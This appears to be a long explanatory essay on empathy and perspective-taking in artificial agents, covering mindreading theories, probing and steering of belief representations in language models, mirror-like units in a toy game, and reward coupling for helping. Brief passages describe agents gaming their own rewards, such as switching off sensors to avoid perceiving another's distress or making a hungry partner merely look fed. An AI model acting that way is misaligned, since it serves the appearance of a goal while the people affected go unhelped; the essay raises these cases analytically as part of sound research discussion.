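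Empathic concern needs something else, a motive directed at B. If A scores its plans by what it expects to perceive, switching off its camera and microphone scores as well as lifting the shelf and takes less effort. A commenter on one essay about artificial empathy compares this to people who like burgers and avoid thinking about how the meat is produced. To show concern, A would have to score its plans by what will happen to B, including things A will never find out about.

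Concern doesn't need shared content, as in the agents that Albarracin and colleagues built. Prinz, in *Against Empathy*, also distinguishes concern from empathy, which he describes as a vicarious emotion.

### What theories of mindreading predict

Philosophers have long debated how people understand one another's minds. According to *theory-theory*, we use general knowledge about minds, for example that people who are trapped usually want to get out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* explains that some supporters of this view think we work out this knowledge as scientists do, while others think it matures with a part of the mind specialised for psychology.

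*Simulation theory* is the view that we use our own minds as models of other people's. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal launched its modern form in two papers in 1986, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*. If my brain can run its own decision-making on your situation, I don't need to store general facts about why people act as they do. Alvin Goldman, another leading simulationist, holds that I first produce a pretend state in myself, then recognise what it is and attribute it to you. Gordon thinks I can imagine the world from your position without having to recognise my own state. Gallese and Goldman linked simulation to the then newly discovered mirror neurons in *Mirror neurons and the simulation theory of mind-reading*.

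Dan Zahavi, who draws on the phenomenologists Edmund Husserl and Edith Stein, rejects both theories' premise that other minds are hidden and that we have to reach them by inference or simulation. He thinks we often see someone's anger in their face and gestures. For him, empathy is this direct experience of another's mind *as* another's, and it doesn't require sharing the emotion.

Simulation theory predicts a high cosine between self and other, but so should theory-theory. Theory-theorists usually hold that we apply the same concepts to ourselves and to others, so they should expect a shared code for the judgement that someone is in distress. To separate the theories, an experimenter would have to compare the activity in A's network when A is in distress, when A judges that A is in distress, and when A judges that B is. Simulation theory predicts that A's judgement about B will draw on the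 activity that occurs when A is in distress, whereas theory-theory requires only that the two judgements resemble each other.

Steering would be a better test. An experimenter could weaken A's own response to being trapped without giving A any new information about trapped robots. A should then underestimate B's distress if simulation theory is right, but its estimate should stay the same if theory-theory is right. The placebo experiments were a similar test in people, but people notice that their own pain has changed and can reason from that. In A, the experimenter could hide the change from the part of the network that makes judgements, if that part is separate.

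A low cosine would not refute simulation theory, because the theory is about reusing a process, and the same process can produce different representations. A language model, for instance, applies the same weights at every position in a text, so it could run one procedure on the narrator's situation and on another character's, and store the results in dissimilar directions.

Zahavi's view is the hardest to test. It suggests that information about B's emotion should be available early in perceptual processing, already tied to B, and should remain when A's own distress is disabled. But his claim is about experience, and an experience that seems direct could still depend on a lot of unconscious inference. Mixed theories, such as the combination of simulation and theory that Goldman came to accept, make the predictions even harder to tell apart. Steering experiments could still favour one theory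 over another in a particular system, but the cosine similarity between two representations isn't enough to decide between them.

### Does sharing come for free?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that representations shared between self and other need no special explanation. An agent that learns to predict the world has to compress its experience. A separate concept of grasping for each individual would take more memory and data, so a good world model will represent an action or state in much the same way whether it is the agent's own or someone else's. Millidge thinks mirror neurons are no stranger than cells that respond to an object wherever it appears, and predicts that artificial networks will develop them when they learn among other agents.

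Millidge argues that this sharing leads to empathy. An agent can't experience every situation to find out how good or bad it is, so it learns a *reward model*, which estimates the reward of new situations from those it has experienced. If B's pain has nearly the same code as A's, A's reward model will tend to assign low reward to B's pain too, even though only A's own pain has ever lowered A's reward. Millidge calls this "proto-empathy" and regards it as a kind of mistaken generalisation. He contrasts this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses the best action by calculation. AIXI would understand other minds extremely well but feel no empathy, because it would use a given utility function instead of a learned reward model that could generalise wrongly.

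The claim about compression is plausible but too strong. It rules out an agent with no shared structure, but the hippocampal maps show that codes can be mostly orthogonal and still have related layouts. What a network shares also depends on its task. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even, and large or small. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two equal groups. Ordinary probes could read all 35 from the network, but cross-decoding worked significantly better than chance only for the two that the network had to report.

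Yang and colleagues derived a formula for this dependence in a simple linear network. Let ν_x be r²/s² for the inputs, and ν_y the same ratio for the outputs that the network has to learn. At the end of training,

cos θ = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

If A only has to report whether *anyone* is in distress, the correct output doesn't depend on role, so ν_y = 0 and the cosine is 1. If A has to report its own distress on one output and B's on another, ν_y = 1. In this second case, if the sight and sound of the two accidents are fairly similar, with a cosine of 0.6, then ν_x = 0.25 and the cosine after training is only 1/3. During training it can rise much higher, close to 1 if the weights start out small, so a half-trained network may look more role-invariant than a fully trained one. In networks with ReLU units, a common non-linear type, the inputs matter more and the outputs less.

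A real agent has to learn many things about itself and others, only some of which depend on role. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* gives Millidge some support, since a world model has to serve many tasks. But we should expect a mixture of shared and separate codes.

### Why the reward model might stop generalising

Steven Byrnes accepts that representations of self and other overlap but denies that overlap alone produces empathic motivation. In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), he points out that tofu and feta look alike and can both be picked up with a fork, yet adults who like one don't automatically like the other. "Me eating tofu" and "my friend Ahmed eating tofu" also overlap, but only the first satisfies my hunger. A child might at first feel good about someone else's hug because it resembles being hugged, but the expected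 reward would never arrive, and the child's reward model would soon learn to distinguish the two.

Both arguments work in the two-unit example. Suppose A has experienced only its own accidents, each worth −4. The smallest weights that fit this experience are about (−0.94, −0.24), and training that starts from weights of zero will find them. They give B's distress a value of −3.5, which is 15/17 of the value of A's own. This is Millidge's proto-empathy, and here its strength equals the cosine. If A then watches B's accidents and learns that they are worth 0 to A, the only weights that fit both kinds of experience are (−0.5, −2). These give B's distress a value of exactly 0, so the empathy disappears even though the representation hasn't changed.

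One possible reply for Millidge is that training often penalises large weights. The corrected weights are about twice as large as the original ones, so such a penalty would leave some of the empathy in place. The closer the cosine is to 1, the larger the correction has to be. Byrnes mentioned a possibility of this kind in a comment on Millidge's essay, but did not know how it would work.

Millidge accepts that people lose some empathy through repeated exposure. He thinks evolution may have built on the initial response, for instance by adding circuits that turn it into sympathy for friends and *Schadenfreude* towards enemies. But if empathy persists because of those circuits, it doesn't come from the reward model alone, and an artificial agent without them might lose it.

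One of Byrnes's commenters suggests that no extra circuit is necessary if others' welfare predicts one's own, as it does for a young animal that depends on its group. If A has to do B's work whenever B is injured, B's accidents are bad for A, and a reward model that counts them as bad is accurate. Byrnes answers that people drop many childhood habits once the incentives change. Even if this habit persisted, it would at first reflect A's interest in its own workload.

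Byrnes seems right about an agent that keeps learning from accurate rewards and can easily tell its own situation from others'. But artificial agents often stop learning after training. If A's weights stay fixed, its mistaken generalisation could last indefinitely for kinds of accident it never saw happen to B.

### Is role-invariance too cheap?

If Millidge is even partly right about world models, almost any capable system will have some role-invariance, including one built to swindle people. A swindler needs to understand fear and may well use the same concept for his own fear and his victim's. Role-invariance is also not specific to mental states. A network that recognises falling will probably represent a falling shelf and a falling lamp in a similar way, and nobody would call that empathy.

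A shared representation could arise easily and still amount to empathy. If affective empathy were a by-product of ordinary learning, that would help to explain why so many mammals seem to have some form of it. But role-invariance is weak evidence of empathy, because it appears just as readily in agents without empathy.

The link to valuation is more informative. In the table of weights, the value of B's distress divided by the value of A's own is 1 for an agent that shares B's distress, 0 for one that merely understands it and −1 for one that enjoys it, while the cosine is always 0.88. Distinguishing empathy from contagion would also require a test of role-binding, and the ratio doesn't show whether A would rather lift the shelf or switch off its camera.

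An experimenter could also check whether the link lasts by continuing to train A on accidents that hurt only B and tracking the ratio. If the ratio quickly falls to 0, A probably responded because it had not yet learned that B's accidents don't hurt A. If the ratio stays well above 0, something other than inexperience is maintaining it, and the experimenter can look for the cause.

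## Do artificial networks represent what another agent sees and believes?

An experimenter can test whether an agent represents what another agent sees or believes before asking whether it shares the other's distress. The first test is easier because there is usually a right answer to compare with the network's activity.

### Competing for food

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) based a task on experiments in which a subordinate chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for food. Two agents and one piece of food are placed on a grid. The dominant agent stays still, facing one of four directions. A neural network controls the subordinate, which gains 1,000 points for reaching the food if the dominant agent cannot see it and loses 1,000 otherwise. The subordinate also loses 0.1 points for each step. The network trained for 20 million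 steps, from more than 20,000 possible starting arrangements.

The team compared two formats for the network's input: a self-centred one, in which the whole scene turns when the subordinate turns, and a map-like one, which keeps fixed coordinates, like the view from an overhead camera. The map-like format worked much better when a network only had to report whether the dominant could see the food. That network exceeded 90% accuracy after four passes through the training data, while the self-centred network had reached only about 83% after 20.

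The result reversed when the agent had to walk to the food as well as work out what the other agent saw. The best agent had self-centred vision and self-centred movements ("forward", "left"). It reached the food in 93% of the episodes where it should have, and stayed away in 99% of those where it should not. With a map and compass movements ("north", "west"), the figures were 78% and 96%. An agent with self-centred vision and compass movements reached the food it should have eaten only 33% of the time, probably because it could not tell which way was north.

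The successful agents may have learned very little about seeing. The dominant has a 180-degree field of view, and there are no obstacles. If it stands at position p and faces in direction d, and the food is at f, it sees the food when

d · (f − p) > 0

leaving aside squares exactly level with it. An agent that avoids food whenever this number is positive will make almost no mistakes. This is the kind of rule that Povinelli and Vonk had in mind, since it mentions only where things are and which way the dominant faces. Labash and colleagues don't claim that their agents reconstructed the dominant's view. They call the achievement "level 0" perspective-taking, meaning level 1 behaviour after extensive training on the same task, whereas children and chimpanzees pass level 1 tests without such training.

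Labash and colleagues also trained linear probes to read from each layer whether the dominant could see the food, and the probes worked reliably in three of the four types of agent. But the reward depended on whether the dominant could see the food, so any agent that earned high rewards had to compute this. Cross-decoding, which tests whether a probe trained on what one agent sees also works for what the other sees, would be more informative, since the network also receives the subordinate's field of view as input. Labash and colleagues trained their probes only on what the dominant saw.

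### Reading a character's beliefs

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has its own activity at each layer, and components called *attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, tested whether beliefs could be read from the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2023. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Each story is followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether Noor would believe the statement and another to predict whether it was actually true.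 The probe for the truth worked on many heads. The probe for Noor's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but its accuracy exceeded 80% on a group in the middle layers.

Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads while the model answered questions about characters' beliefs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the character saw the change (true belief), when the character missed it (false belief), and for both versions of the same story.

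| Model and direction added | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, away from "true in fact" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral, "true for the character, false in fact" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, "true for the character, false in fact" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

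Steering along the direction for the character's belief had no effect by itself. Mistral improved only when steering also reduced the influence of the facts, which suggests that it had some information about Noor's belief but that the facts usually overrode it. Steering raised DeepSeek's score on false beliefs but lowered its score on true ones, and the model got both versions right hardly more often than before. It may only have become more likely to answer that a character is mistaken.

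*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story to test 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. Probes for the facts approached 100% accuracy and reached 95% even in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. Probes for the character's belief reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. Further training on instructions and human feedback raised the accuracy of the belief probes in Llama-2-7B by as much as 29 percentage points. Control tasks suggested that the larger models' results were not an artefact of powerful probes.

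However, the readings of characters' beliefs generally became less accurate when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement or added an irrelevant statement from another story. Accuracy fell even when they specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, which should have helped. It rose when they stated the character's initial belief. The accuracy of the readings of the facts barely changed, staying at around 95% even with the irrelevant statement.

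A model may have the ability even when the readings are fragile. Bortoletto and colleagues added a single steering vector, the average difference between right and wrong completions, and the share of cases in which Llama-2-13B-chat got both versions right rose from 47% to 91%. Unlike DeepSeek, it improved on both true and false beliefs. But a vector made this way could also encode something more general about right answers.

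Similar results exist for models that process video. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,296 short films of two agents moving between three rooms, where a closed door blocks an agent's view. In LLaVA-Next-Video, many attention heads from the middle layers onwards distinguished what the main agent believed from what an all-knowing viewer would believe, and steering those heads improved the model's answers. The films came with text describing what each agent could perceive, so the model did not have to infer this from the video alone.

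### Is the all-knowing reader a "self"?

Zhu and colleagues describe the probe for the facts as reading the model's own belief, hence the "self" in their title. This is misleading because the model has no role in Noor's story, and the probe only has to detect whether a statement is true in the story. The pitcher ends up with almond milk in both versions, so a probe could succeed just by detecting whether the statement matches the last change described. This shortcut is more plausible because even a tiny model scores 95%.

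*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses the term *situation model* for a coherent representation of the agents and events in a passage. On this account, a language model probably needs a situation model before it can attribute beliefs that differ from an all-knowing observer's. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that investigates how other AI systems work. In the model Pythia-1B, the system found attention heads for world knowledge, for personal belief and for beliefs attributed to others, and disabling the heads confirmed what they did.

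A language model can have states that are more plausibly about itself. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes ten models trained on short reactions that expressed one of six beliefs about the self, such as being worthless, of the kind cognitive therapists look for in patients. The models' answers to a clinical questionnaire then shifted towards the trained belief by 14 to 24 percentage points, even on parts that the training had not covered. Such a belief belongs to the character the model plays and affects how that character reacts.

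The distinction matters for empathy because comparing Noor's belief with the facts does not compare self with other. To do that, the experimenter would have to give the model a role, such as the barista who missed the swap, and compare how it represents its own mistaken belief with how it represents the same mistake in someone else.

### How a model looks up a belief

A successful probe leaves open how the model arrived at the belief. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process through the 80 layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Suppose that Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, neither seeing what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. It does so in roughly these steps:

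1. It marks each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the cup is the second object and coffee is the second drink.
2. It copies the marks for each character and object to the token for the matching drink. The activity at "coffee" now includes "second character, second object" alongside "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their marks to the last token of the prompt.
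4. An attention head at the last token finds the drink with matching marks and retrieves "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the *binding lookback*.
5. Another attention head uses "second drink" to find the word itself and retrieves "coffee". This is the *answer lookback*.

The evidence comes from *interchange interventions*, in which researchers run the model on two stories and copy the activity at one token and layer from the second run into the first. Suppose in the second story Carla first fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with water. If the last token already holds the answer, copying its activity should change "coffee" to "tea". It did so in all 80 test cases, but only after layer 56. Between layers 34 and 52, the same operation made the model answer "beer", which is the wrong answer to the first story and doesn't appear in the second. But beer is the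 first drink in the first story, just as tea is in the second, so the copied activity must have held the position of the answer and not the word, which a probe would probably not have shown as clearly.

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer to what Bob believes the cup contains changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues found that the model forms a mark at the sentence about visibility and later uses it to retrieve information about the character Bob can see. Swapping the activity at that sentence changed the answer only up to about layer 23, and swapping it at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when both were swapped, as expected if the model has to match two copies of the mark there. The retrieved information seems to be the observed character's order mark, though stories with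 only two characters can't settle this.

Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results. The test stories were all simple ones that the model already answered correctly. Since Bob and Carla handle different objects, Bob may not know what is in the cup, but he has no false belief about it.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines false beliefs using sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." One small set of directions in the models' activity held the colour. Directions found by swapping Anna's colour also controlled the model's answer about the real colour, about 90% as well as directions found for that purpose. A different set of directions, at the end of the question, determined whether the model reported Anna's colour or the real one. When Steele and colleagues removed the directions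 for belief from OLMo-2-7B, its correct answers about Anna fell from 96% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

In the terms used for the storeroom robots, the colour directions are role-invariant and the directions at the question do the role-binding. Reality has no special status in this arrangement. Steele and colleagues report that their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), found the same format for fictional, counterfactual and past situations. This is another reason not to call the facts of a story the model's "self".

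The models also inferred a character's beliefs from what that character saw. If Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red and Carol sees only Anna paint it, Carol should think the cup is blue. Changing whom Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of cases. Models with about 3 billion parameters were unreliable at this task, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

### Information that an agent doesn't seem to use

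Steele and colleagues found that a probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality. But the directions that controlled the answer at that point did not encode this difference.

An agent may also hold information about another's intentions without using it. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) found that when agents were trained to cover different spots on a plane, a linear decoder could read one agent's goal from another's hidden layers. The agents also developed preferences for particular goals, so the decoder may have picked up a partner's habits as well as its current intention.

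A small personal project, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, tested whether such information affected behaviour. Two agents had to reach separate goals through three narrow corridors without colliding, and each was given only its own goal. A probe on one agent's activity predicted which corridor its partner was heading for. The probe's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, rose from 0.34 at the start, about chance, to 0.90 by the fifth step. But steering the agent along the probe's directions barely changed its immediate choices and did not change its route. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had more effect than a random vector.

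There are several possible reasons. The project's author thinks the most likely one is that the direction that best predicts the partner's goal differs from the one the agent uses to choose its actions. The agent could also watch its partner, and a fresh view of the partner walking left may soon have overridden an artificial belief that it was going right. The probe may not have found an intention at all, since by the fifth step the partner's position could give its corridor away. The two agents shared one set of weights as well, so the decoded goal might partly reflect how the agent would itself behave with that goal. (That would be interesting in its own right, as it is close to what simulation theory predicts.)

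Language models show a weaker version of the same gap. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) steered models playing simple forms of poker towards believing that the opponent held a stronger card. The models' play changed consistently, but much less than it would have if they had fully acted on that belief.

A representation can influence behaviour even when steering with it fails. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a probe that could predict fairly well how settled an agent was on its own choice of action. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random direction. Replacing the whole pattern of activity over 12 tokens produced the intended action in 20.8% of cases. The activity did influence the choice, but adding a single direction was too crude to show it. Steering can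 work well in game-playing agents. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adding a direction that meant "never step here" to chosen squares changed the route an agent planned through a box-pushing puzzle. That direction concerned the agent's own next moves, which are much closer to its output than a partner's destination is.

Some agents fail to act on others' beliefs even when instructed to consider them. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) placed two agents in a room with two boxes, one of which held a reward. One agent knew which box held the reward and had to guide or mislead the other through movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. Instructing vision-language models to take account of the other agent's beliefs did not reliably change their behaviour, although a system with a purpose-built module for reasoning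 about beliefs succeeded in every condition. Yan et al. tested fairly small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and did not examine their internal activity.

### Is a belief easier to pin down than a feeling?

Perspective-taking about beliefs seems easier to define by representations than affective empathy does, for three reasons. First, an experimenter can write down the content of a belief in advance, which let Prakash and colleagues predict that a particular swap would produce the word "beer". Second, a false belief requires a model to separate what someone believes from what is true, since it must keep blue and red separate to answer correctly about both Anna and the cup. Third, a model can represent someone's belief without sharing it. It can record that Noor expects oat milk without expecting oat milk itself, so experimenters don't have to decide how similar the two states must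 be, as they do under de Vignemont and Singer's second condition for empathy.

One could say that A takes B's perspective on some matter if A has an internal state that meets four conditions:

1. it carries what B sees or believes;
2. it changes when B's evidence changes, even if the facts stay the same;
3. it is tied to B and not to some other agent;
4. altering it changes what A says or does about B in the way the new content predicts.

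Llama-3-70B comes close to meeting all four criteria in the stories about Bob and Carla. Labash's agents probably meet the first two. Their experiment did not test the fourth, nor the third, because the grid had only one other agent. The agent in the corridors may meet the first but has not been shown to meet the fourth.

The definition doesn't fully solve Povinelli and Vonk's problem. "Carla put coffee in the cup" and "Carla believes there is coffee in the cup" involve the same person, cup and drink, and a model could answer many questions about belief just by recording who did or saw what. *Are language models rational?* (2024) similarly argues that a model's internal state doesn't count as one of its own beliefs just because it carries information, since beliefs have their own standards of correctness. A representation of Noor's belief is correct if it matches what Noor thinks, even when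 Noor is wrong about the milk.

Whiten's idea of an intervening variable suggests a test. If what Noor saw, was told and inferred all fed into one state that guided predictions about her, that state would be better described as a record of her beliefs than as a record of events. There is some evidence for such a state. Steele and colleagues found that directions learned from beliefs stated in the text also controlled beliefs that the model inferred from what a character saw, and vice versa. Zhu and colleagues used questions about belief to find a direction, then used it to steer Mistral's predictions of what characters would do. Correct predictions for characters with false beliefs rose modestly, from 30% to 40%.

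The same approach works for cognitive empathy, because "B is afraid" also has content that an experimenter can check, but not for affective empathy, which also depends on A's own fear. The shared colour directions are further evidence that role-invariance arises easily, since they respond in the same way to Anna's belief and to the facts, in a task that involves no feeling.

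## Do artificial agents that share states between self and other behave better?

Several researchers have built artificial agents that share something between self and other, and most report that the agents help more or deceive less. The shared element may be a unit in a network, a term in a reward, or a language model's response to a pair of prompts. Better behaviour in these experiments also has explanations that have little to do with empathy.

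### Frog and Toad

Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for artificial counterparts of mirror neurons in a simple game. Frog and Toad hop along a strip 32 squares wide, which scrolls as they advance. Rough ground drains their energy, and a character that runs out is stuck until it catches a fly or the other character helps. Both must stay on the strip, so if Toad is stuck, Frog soon has to stop too. Frog can hop one square, jump for a fly, leap five squares using one unit of energy, or give up one unit to give Toad two.

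Wyrick generated about six million game states from random play, wrote a function that labelled each one with a roughly optimal move for Frog, and trained small networks to predict the labels, so no agent learned by playing this game. "Self" therefore means Frog, the character whose move the network predicts, and "other" means Toad. Wyrick tried 50 combinations of settings and saved more than 3,500 snapshots of the networks during training.

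To find mirror-like units, Wyrick averaged each unit's activity over game states in which neither character was in distress, only Frog was, only Toad was, or both were. The unit's Mirror Neuron Score is

score = min(rise under Frog's distress, rise under Toad's distress)

where both rises start from the average when neither character is in distress. Taking the smaller rise prevents a unit from scoring well by responding to only one of them. The mean score across a network's units is its Checkpoint Mirror Neuron Index.

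The table shows four first-layer units from a network with two hidden layers of 17 units. The network chose the labelled move in 92.1% of test states.

| Unit | Neither | Frog only | Toad only | Both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1N3 | 0.00471 | 0.04827 | 0.03987 | 0.10065 | 0.03516 |
| L1N7 | 0.00270 | 0.05432 | 0.03930 | 0.12933 | 0.03660 |
| L1N9 | 0.02035 | 0.01283 | 0.07424 | 0.01121 | −0.00752 |
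| L1N11 | 0.03000 | 0.03451 | 0.09562 | 0.03632 | 0.00451 |

For L1N3, the rise is 0.04356 (0.04827 − 0.00471) under Frog's distress and 0.03516 (0.03987 − 0.00471) under Toad's. Its score is the smaller rise, 0.03516. Elsewhere the paper gives the Frog average as 0.0424, but this doesn't change the score because Toad's rise is still smaller. Wyrick classed L1N3, L1N7 and two other units as mirror-like. L1N9 and L1N11 respond strongly only when Toad alone is in distress.

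### A detector for the number 9

The network receives each game state as 100 numbers, 32 of which show where the players are and what they are doing. A hopping Frog appears as a 4 and a hopping Toad as a 5, but either character in distress appears as a 9. The input therefore represents distress in a role-invariant way before the network has learned anything.

A unit that only adds up the 32 player numbers still counts as mirror-like. Its total is 4 + 5 = 9 when both characters are hopping, 9 + 5 = 14 when only Frog is in distress and 4 + 9 = 13 when only Toad is. The rises are 5 and 4, so the unit scores 4. Its total is highest, at 18, when both characters are in distress.

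All four of Wyrick's mirror-like units were also most active when both characters were in distress. Wyrick attributes this to uncertainty, arguing that with two 9s on the strip, the network can't distinguish the characters and so relies on what it has learned about both. But a unit that only detects 9s would also respond more strongly to two 9s than to one.

When only one character is in distress, the network can identify which one, because the other still appears as a 4 or a 5. So the networks may well contain role-binding, and L1N9 and L1N11 suggest that this one does. The mirror-like units are more doubtful. One could test them by coding Toad's distress as 10, or by giving each character its own set of inputs, and then retraining. If some units still responded to both kinds of distress, the network would have learned to group the two kinds together.

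### Which units lead to helping?

The index peaked early, at about the point where the error on new game states fell below 0.06, and then declined while the networks kept getting better at choosing moves. Wyrick suggests that sharing is richest when a network most needs to be flexible. A simpler explanation is that the right move depends on who is in distress, since Frog can help a stuck Toad but can't help itself that way. Training would then favour representing the two cases differently, as in the two-factor analysis of Yang and colleagues.

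Wyrick also traced the positive weights leading out of the mirror-like units. All four units feed into a second-layer unit, L2N0, whose only positive connection to a move is to *leap*. Leaping carries Frog over rough ground but does not help Toad, so Wyrick calls this a self-preservation circuit. It pushes Frog to get away when there is distress on the strip, which resembles personal distress more than empathy.

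A different second-layer unit, L2N7, leads to *help*. Its only positive inputs come from L1N9 and L1N11, the units that pick out Toad's distress, so this route to helping bypasses the mirror-like units.

Wyrick's best candidate for affective empathy is a third unit, L2N1, which also leads to *help* and receives input from both kinds of unit. The published figures count against Wyrick's argument that L2N1 handles Toad's distress as if it were Frog's own. If one multiplies each positive weight into L2N1 by the rise in the sending unit's activity when Toad is in distress, about three-quarters of the total comes from L1N9 and L1N11. L2N1 also barely responds to Frog's own distress. Its average activity rises from 0.0028 to 0.0033 when Frog is in distress, compared with 0.0096 when Toad is.

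Weights show which routes are available, but not how much each one matters. Disabling the four mirror-like units and counting how often the network still chose *help* would be more informative. Wyrick accepts that the network has no identity or awareness of others, and reports similar patterns in transformers, the type of network used in language models. The study does show that a small network can develop separate routes for self-protection and for help, and that mirror-like units can serve self-protection.

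### Putting the partner's needs into the reward

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, took a more direct approach with agents that learn from reward. They based their first task on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent (the Possessor) has food, and the other (the Partner) can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step, High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until the agent gets food. The Possessor can eat, which restores its own energy, or pass the food, which restores the Partner's. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

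The Possessor's reward is proportional to the fall in its *drive*, a number that measures how far it is from the state it should be in. The drive is −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 when its energy is High and −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00 when it is Low, so recovering is worth about 2.94. In the version that Yoshida and Man call affective empathy, they add half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

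Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. If the Possessor eats, nothing changes. If it passes the food, it has a 10% chance of becoming Low itself, which lowers its expected reward at that step by about 0.29. The added term gives it 1.47 for the Partner's recovery, so with that term, passing raises its expected reward by about 1.18.

Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor. The first had no information about the Partner's energy and no stake in it. It rarely passed food, and its episodes stayed short. The second had what they call cognitive empathy, meaning it could observe the Partner's energy, but it did no better. This was predictable, because knowing that the Partner is Low doesn't change the −0.29.

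The third Possessor had the coupled drive but couldn't observe the Partner. It passed food so often that the Partner had more than it needed. The fourth had the coupled drive and could also observe the Partner. It passed food more selectively, when the Partner was Low. Both coupled versions sustained the two agents through long episodes. The results were similar when the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares, and in an open field where either agent could be immobilised by an accident until the other fed it.

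This is good evidence that knowing about another's need and being moved by it are separate, and that an agent helps most efficiently when both are present. It is weaker evidence about shared representations, because coupling changes the reward and the Possessor's network could still represent the two energies in completely different ways. Yoshida and Man didn't compare those representations.

Their name for the coupling is defensible, because the Partner's need lowers the Possessor's reward just as the Possessor's own need does. This provides the link to valuation that affective empathy requires. But the Possessor's energy doesn't fall when the Partner's does, and the Possessor would gain nothing by looking away, because its reward depends on the Partner's true energy. In those respects the coupling is closer to empathic concern.

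### Reading a partner's expression

Real agents can't read each other's energy directly, so in a further experiment Yoshida and Man gave each agent an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. Both agents used the same network. The Possessor learned a decoder that recovered its own energy from its own expression, then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression.

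The agent is in effect doing its own cross-decoding, which also makes it a small working model of simulation theory. The method works because Yoshida and Man made the two bodies alike. If the Partner expressed hunger differently from the Possessor, the Possessor would misread it.

The table shows the average episode length in steps for the row of squares, over 20 runs, with 95% confidence intervals. For comparison, Yoshida and Man left some decoders untrained, with random weights.

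| The Possessor's use of the expression | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes it | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Observes the decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupled to the decoded energy | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupled, and observes the expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupled, and observes the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Coupling again made the difference, and surprisingly it lengthened survival even when the decoder was untrained and its readings were presumably wrong. Yoshida and Man have no firm explanation, but note that this didn't happen in the first task, where energy was only High or Low. Perhaps a random decoder's output still varied smoothly with the Partner's energy, so that feeding the Partner often happened to lower that output. If so, some of these Possessors were helping a Partner without accurately sharing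 its state.

Decoding also creates a loophole, because a Possessor coupled to the *decoded* energy would benefit from anything that made the Partner look well fed, whether or not it was. The agents in this experiment had no way to make a hungry Partner look well fed, but a more capable agent might.

Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, use an agent's own workings to answer the prior question of which things in the environment are agents. They trained one agent to collect food on a grid and another to head for the lower-left edge. Their system started from the first agent's network and watched the second, alongside a decoy that moved at random. After 35 episodes it performed almost as well as the second agent, which it was imitating, so the decoy had evidently not misled it. Kuhn and colleagues describe this task as purely epistemic. They hope eventually to combine the inferred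 goals with the system's own, and Yoshida and Man's results suggest that helping would begin at that step.

### How much concern, and for whom?

Albarracin and colleagues' concern parameter λ has almost the same form as Yoshida and Man's coupling. Weights of 1 for oneself and 0.5 for the partner, a ratio of 2 to 1, correspond to λ = 1/3. The designer sets the weights in both cases, but Albarracin and colleagues call theirs empathic concern rather than affective empathy.

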